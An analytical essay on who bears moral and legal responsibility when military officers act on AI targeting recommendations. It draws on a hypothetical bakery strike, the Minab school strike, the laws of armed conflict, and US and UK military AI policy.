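### Is relying on software like relying on an informant?

Officers have always acted on claims they couldn't check. A commander who orders a strike on the word of an experienced scout is usually not to blame if the scout turns out to be wrong. It is reasonable to defer to the scout because he has been right before, the commander can question him, and he has to answer for what he says. Only some of these reasons apply to software, so the same excuse may not cover an officer who trusted a good program.

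An AI detector can have a much better track record than any scout. A force can test a detector on 10,000 images, while an informant may have supplied six reports, only four of which anyone could confirm. But the detector's record is good evidence only for the version the force tested, used in conditions similar to those of the test.

Questioning works less well on an AI system than on a human informant. An officer who asks an informant how he knows something may learn that he is repeating what his cousin told him. A detector can't answer that question, and a language model's answer may not describe what led to its earlier output. The best substitute is to open the evidence the system used and check whether it supports the claim.

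Software is weakest on accountability. An informant who invents a target may lose his pay or his freedom, but software has no pay or freedom to lose. Some philosophers think that telling somebody something resembles giving a guarantee, because the speaker accepts part of the blame if it is false. Advice from software comes without that guarantee.

Wood distinguishes performance trust, which concerns whether someone or something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. An AI system's record of finding vehicles supports only performance trust. Its lack of moral character is sometimes an advantage, since an informant may name a man over a debt, while software has no personal motives. But an enemy can feed it false data, and the company that sells it has its own interests.

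If an officer reasonably relies on an analyst who was careless, much of the blame passes to the analyst. If she relies on software, the blame can pass only to people, such as those who built, tested or vouched for it. Devitt argues that when a language model interprets military documents, an expert needs to verify and then vouch for its interpretation. A force could do something similar for detectors by having a named tester sign for each version's error rate in stated conditions. Pilots rely on altimeters without questioning them, but someone has calibrated each one and signed the record.

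### Taking the blame and passing it on

After an accident, people often blame the nearest operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of a person who had little control over how the technology behaved.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protections. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. This was a serious mistake, but the design made it harder to recognise and correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the aircraft's angle to the airflow became extreme,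 the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

The official investigators listed system feedback and training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

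Operators don't always get blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have learned of the overdoses from the machine. Investigators had also traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

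Targeting has some of the features that worry Elish. A file records who approved a strike, but probably not who chose the detector's training images. Secrecy can also hide the approver's identity, and the public still doesn't know who approved the Minab strike. Elish chose her cases to explain a concept, so they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She is also writing about public perceptions, and she accepts that the operators made mistakes.

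The opposite worry is that people will blame the machine to avoid responsibility. An officer who didn't check the system's advice, or a commander who gave her no time to check it, can say "the system flagged it." If investigators accept this explanation too easily, people have less reason to check. But if investigators punish operators too readily, operators may stop reporting doubts and near misses, and the force will learn less about the software.

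### How people assign blame

Kneer and Christen tested how the public assigns blame in a case based on Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online and analysed the answers of 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. All participants then rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

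The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as a large effect.

| Country | People analysed | How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Participants still rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale on average, although in Japan the rating was not clearly different from the midpoint. The average rating for the pilot and the general combined did not differ significantly between the two versions. Participants therefore left no responsibility gap. They blamed the general more and the pilot less, and they also gave the AI some of the blame, although almost no philosopher thinks a machine can deserve it.

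The philosopher John Danaher has warned that when nobody deserves punishment, people's desire to punish somebody could lead them to punish the wrong person. Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that this desire can't justify punishment in such cases.

The experiment only loosely resembles an advised decision. Its AI committed a deliberate war crime, and no operator reviewed its choice. In the bakery case, the officer approves the strike, so the public might treat her more like the human pilot and blame her most. The three countries are all rich democracies, and the participants read only one short story.

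In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), participants could punish people instead of rating them. Kneer and Christen report that superiors in that study escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. They call this consistent with their own results, because the general in their study received less blame for the AI's crime than the human pilot did for his. But the general also received more blame for sending the AI than for sending a human, which seems to conflict with the punishment finding. People may not punish in proportion to the responsibility they assign.

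Adding people to a decision may also reduce the punishment each of them receives. *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,002 participants assigned less punishment to individuals who had caused a death together than to those who had acted alone. They did so because each individual in a group seemed to have contributed less to the death. This applied to deliberate and accidental deaths but not to failed attempts. The finding isn't specific to AI, but a targeting process with seven people could have the same effect.

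These experiments help predict how the public will treat an operator, but they can't establish what the operator deserves, because participants were also willing to blame a machine.

### Four people and one bakery

Suppose an investigator finds that nothing urgent required the force to hit so many targets on the day it struck the bakery.

| Person | Knew | Could have done | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
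| Data steward | A third of the district's entries were over two years old | Warn headquarters, which she did in writing, but not recheck 40,000 entries | The best records her staff could manage, and a warning about the rest |
| Analyst | The building matched the entry, and vans stood at its doors | Spend 30 seconds opening a second screen, which gave the entry's age as 26 months | A check that the evidence was current |
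| Approving officer | The file called the use "confirmed" but gave no date | Ask for the date or send the file back | A real review, and a refusal if she had doubts |
| Commander | The steward's warning, and a test in which two-minute reviews missed most old entries | Allow ten minutes, or strike fewer targets | A pace at which the others could do their jobs |

All four helped to cause the deaths. The steward deserves little or no blame, because she did what she could. The analyst deserves some, although a 30-second check would have taken a quarter of his time and his training had never covered dates. The officer's blame is harder to judge, because an experienced officer should wonder when somebody confirmed the use, but she had reason to think the analyst had checked. The commander deserves the most blame, since he knew about the risk, had a reasonable alternative and controlled everyone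 else's time. An investigator who looked only for the last person able to find the date might blame only the analyst.

Changing a single fact can change the verdict a great deal.

| Changed fact | New verdict |
|---|---|
| The steward never sent her warning | She deserves some of the blame, and the commander slightly less, because he still had the test |
| The officer's screen displayed the entry's age in red | She was reckless, and the commander is still to blame for the pace |
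| The supplier falsely assured the commander that the software holds back old entries | The supplier shares the blame, but the commander keeps some because the test should have made him doubt the assurance |
| Rockets from the area were hitting a city, and only fast strikes could stop them | The commander may deserve no blame |
| The steward confirmed the entry the day before, then the army left overnight and displaced families moved in | Probably nobody deserves blame |
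| The building was still a workshop | There are no wrongful deaths to answer for, but everyone was as careless as before |

Even if nobody deserves blame, the force owes an account to the families of any civilians it killed. The officer who approved the strike can explain what was in the file and why she accepted it. She may never have learned why she had only two minutes to decide, so the commander has to explain that.

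## What do law and military rules require of someone who acts on AI advice?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no special rules for AI advice. It applies to the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use. The officer in the bakery case has the same legal duties whether the tip came from software or from a scout. What those duties require is less clear when software has prepared the case and the officer has two minutes to review it.

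### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, stresses that last phrase, under which a building's use ten years ago doesn't make it a target today. When in doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, attackers must presume that it is civilian.

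*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose the software wrongly lists the bakery as an army workshop with no civilians inside. The planner weighs the military advantage of destroying a workshop against zero civilian deaths, and the strike easily passes the test because the planner has reasoned correctly from false information.

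*Precautions* are meant to get the facts right. Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the main ones.

| Duty under Article 57 | What it could mean when software gives advice |
|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Commanders think about civilians when they choose the software, its settings and the pace |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Someone checks the recommendation against current evidence, preferably from another source |
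| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Planners check the software's estimate of who is nearby before they accept its choice of weapon |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military | A crew that sees customers outside the "workshop" can stop and report it |

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This includes the approving commander and the targeteers who prepare the plan. An analyst who only confirms a label may not be doing either, although a careless label makes the duty harder for everyone else to meet. Just Security concludes that targeting officers, military lawyers and commanders share the task, and that none of them can simply accept a classification already in a database.

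Britain is a party to the Protocol, but the United States never ratified it. Some of its rules bind the United States anyway as customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally binding. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) lists the duties of constant care, verification and feasible precautions among these rules. Since a 2023 revision, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, which has criticised the strike, but defenders of the military rely on the same manual.

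### What is feasible when the attacker sets the pace?

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said it understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The American manual describes the standard as due regard or diligence, and says that attackers do not have to do everything possible.

*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, uses that passage to argue that the strike may have been lawful. According to the post, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day, and no force can examine every target as closely as journalists later examined this one.

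A reviewer with two minutes per target has a good defence for not doing a 20-minute check. That defence is much weaker for the commanders who decided how many targets to hit. Kumar quotes commentators who say that a measure may be feasible for a senior commander but beyond a junior one's authority, so the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command. If it didn't, a force could reduce its legal duties just by planning more strikes.

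Commanders can have good reasons to act quickly. A large first strike may destroy missiles before the enemy fires them, and the law allows commanders to weigh that advantage. But the reason has to apply to the specific target. A mobile launcher may be gone in an hour, while a building will still be there tomorrow, even if the people and equipment inside have left.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 planned targets are fixed buildings whose database entries are more than two years old. At 20 minutes each, 20 analysts could check them in two and a half hours. A commander could hold back those 150 and strike the other 850 on schedule. He might still refuse to delay those strikes if surprise mattered enough, but he would need a better reason than a shortage of time. Analysts could also do these checks before a war starts. Just Security emphasises that the school in Minab was a fixed site that American satellites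 could observe, and finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data with a duty to do everything feasible.

AI can also make more precautions feasible. If software can compare a ten-year-old image with last week's in a few seconds, a commander can no longer say that the comparison would take too long.

### The reasonable commander and the machine

The law judges attackers by what they knew or could have found out at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had destroyed homes and roads to slow a Soviet advance that never came, but the judges accepted that the danger had looked real to him.

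The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave a fuller version of the test in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal judged proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. The "reasonable use" requirement matters for AI advice because a date on a second screen is available to the officer, even if the main screen doesn't display it.

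The law sets no figure for how accurate software must be before an officer may rely on it. A sensible court would probably ask whether the force had tested this version on similar targets in similar conditions, whether the officer knew what the software didn't check, and whether any evidence contradicted its advice. It would also consider how much time the officer had and how many people a mistake could kill.

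On those criteria, an officer watching a tank in open desert on live video can reasonably accept a well-tested detector's label for it, but an officer with no urgent reason to strike can't reasonably accept the workshop label on the bakery without asking how old the label is. The reported practice in Gaza of relying on a list that was about 90% right is harder to classify, because the officer knows that roughly one name in ten is wrong but has no evidence about which, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption that someone is a civilian. An attacker can also act unreasonably by ignoring good software. If a reliable detector labels a vehicle as an ambulance, a commander needs a reason to treat it as a troop carrier.

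Marta Bo applies the duty to take precautions to the people who set up the software. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she argues that planners who could have configured a platform to use recent data, but failed to, would breach this duty by that omission alone. She says such platforms have functions that flag the age of their data. If Maven lacked some of these functions until after the strike, as later reporting suggests, the failure may have been relying on it without checking what it lacked.

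### When does a mistake become a crime?

An unlawful attack isn't automatically a war crime. Kumar and Bo agree that failing to take feasible precautions breaches the law but is not in itself a war crime. To convict an individual, a court must also examine that person's state of mind.

It is disputed whether a reasonable mistake breaks the law. One view, set out in Just Security, is that distinction is an objective rule, so attacking a school violates it whatever the attacker believed. The American position is that an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful has not broken the rule. On either view, failing to verify the target can be a separate violation.

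| Form of responsibility | Who can be responsible | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians or civilian objects, under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | Individuals | Intent and knowledge |
| Wilfully attacking civilians, as the Yugoslavia tribunal defined it | Individuals | Intent or recklessness |
| Command responsibility, under the Rome Statute | Military commanders | Knew, or should have known, of subordinates' crimes |
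| Dereliction of duty, under the US military code | Members of the armed forces | Knew, or should have known, of the duty and at least negligently failed to do it |
| State responsibility for failing to take precautions | The state | No criminal intent needed |

A mistake of fact is a defence under the Rome Statute if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. An officer who believes software that mislabels a bakery as a military target doesn't intend to attack a civilian object, even if the belief is careless. So the more officers trust a system, the harder it is to convict them of intentionally attacking civilian objects when the system is wrong.

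#### The dispute over recklessness

A reckless attacker knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge and scholar, wrote in 1999 that someone who shells a town at high risk to civilians can be guilty even without wanting to kill them. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its study of customary law, have taken a similar view.

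American military law generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. After US forces hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military investigated and found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It declined to call the attack a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Kumar acknowledges that experts don't fully agree on the point.

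The best reason to include recklessness is that an officer could otherwise protect himself by not checking the date. But all intelligence carries some risk of error, and a loose standard could make any commander who acts on it a criminal, which is the best reason for caution.

Software makes recklessness harder to judge because it allows so many strikes at once. Suppose one in 100 database entries is wrong, and a commander orders 1,000 strikes based on them. Each strike has only a 1% chance of hitting the wrong building, which a court might not call a serious risk. But the commander should expect about ten wrong strikes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. A prosecutor usually has to prove recklessness about a particular attack, even though the commander's worst decision may have been the plan as a whole.

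#### Commanders, dereliction and the state

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crime. Just Security writes that the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the Statute applies the "consciously disregarded" test to civilian superiors. The subordinates must still have committed a crime, so a commander is not liable under this doctrine if everyone below them made an honest mistake.

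Dereliction of duty is easier to prove, because prosecutors don't have to show that the accused meant to hit a civilian building. But they do have to show that the accused had a duty and neglected it. If a force's procedures ask only for a quick look at each recommendation, an officer who does that may not have neglected any duty, though the person who wrote the procedures might have. The offence covers only members of the armed forces, so it wouldn't apply to a civilian database analyst or a contractor.

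A state is responsible for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty. The United States accepted this in the Hague Convention of 1907, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A state can't avoid this responsibility by blaming the software, because its own officers chose to act on the output. According to Kumar, a state that breaks the law must make full reparation and prosecute its own war criminals where appropriate. In practice, the United States has usually offered payments without admitting wrongdoing.

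### What lawyers and investigators concluded about Minab

Just Security published its analysis within weeks of the strike, when a preliminary American inquiry had pointed to outdated intelligence. It concluded that failing to verify the school's status broke the rules on precautions, whatever the attackers believed. It thought a war crimes conviction under the Rome Statute was unlikely, since nobody in the targeting chain seemed to have known the building was a school. Dereliction of duty, in its view, was the more realistic charge. It added that if Maven had passed on the old classification, the software might have "laundered" the error by making it look like fresh analysis.

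That assessment relied on the lack of evidence that commanders had been warned, and it came before CNN reported the database warnings. If someone saw such a warning on the Minab entry and went ahead, the case for recklessness is much stronger. A general warning that many entries were old would be weaker evidence of recklessness.

In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence. The mission said the United States had struck while "aware of a substantial risk of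 striking a civilian object". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

The mission also said that the Americans had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not verify it adequately. Earlier reports had described only an old entry for a military building. Both accounts could be true, but intelligence about a person's whereabouts would have to be recent, and would have given staff another reason to look at the building again.

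Lawyers who do not support the American position have criticised the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the mission's analysis unconvincing, though its writer has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in this conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

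The finding seems open to challenge on two points: whether the attack was "indiscriminate" and whether the attackers were aware of the risk. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and precise missiles hitting the intended building look more like a mistaken direct attack. The mission appears to reason that an attack on an unverified target isn't properly directed at a military objective. On awareness, the United States didn't answer the mission's questions or release its own investigation, so the mission had to infer what the attackers knew. A prosecutor would also have to show which person was aware of the risk, because a state can't stand trial for a war crime.

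*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* offers the defence that a careful officer might still have thought the building was military. It had once been the base's headquarters, a wall could have been protection against blasts, and children of Revolutionary Guard personnel attended the school, so uniformed parents may have come and gone. The post also argues that Iran should have moved the children away from the base. These points would help an officer who had looked at the evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion, but would help much less if staff never looked. Iran's failure to protect its children would not release the United States from its own duties.

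Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House called the work of the UN's Human Rights Council "unserious nonsense" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but that does not rebut a finding of recklessness. The experts' report isn't legally binding. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the court could try someone for the strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

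### American and British military rules

The Pentagon's main policy on human judgement and weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot.

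The directive only partly covers decision support. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out or prioritise targets, as long as an operator selects which to attack. A missile system with a built-in recommendation screen would therefore fit this definition. A separate platform such as Maven, which advises on targets for many weapons, is not a weapon system in the ordinary sense. The directive's toughest requirement, that senior officials review a weapon before development and again before use, is meant for autonomous weapons and largely exempts semi-autonomous ones.

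Congress has mostly followed the same division between autonomous weapons and decision support systems. The defence act for the 2024 fiscal year required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and the next year's act required regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Neither act requires the Pentagon to report how long officers spend on recommendations from decision support systems. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked Congress to hold a hearing on how American forces now tell civilians from combatants, including the role of AI.

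The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, is broader than Directive 3000.09. It covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. It implements principles that require human responsibility for a system to be clear and the people who use its output to understand it well enough for their job. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers to oversee responsible use. JSP 936 is more relevant to a targeteer than the directive, but neither sets a minimum time for reviewing a target.

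A similar gap appeared in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. The two sides were arguing about whether a contract could forbid removing the person altogether, but Anthropic's limit, as publicly described, would have allowed an officer to approve each of Claude's recommendations after a glance. Bo notes widespread reports that American forces had used Maven with Claude in a number of strikes, though not necessarily in Minab.

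### The Geneva mandate

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. A month before the conference, 163 states had urged negotiations on such a treaty in a UN resolution, and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to them.

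The mandate covers autonomous weapons, which the expert group's earlier drafts defined in roughly the usual way. Maven falls outside that definition because a person orders the strike. Unless governments widen the definition, even a binding treaty would not add to the duties Maven's users already have under Article 57 and customary law.
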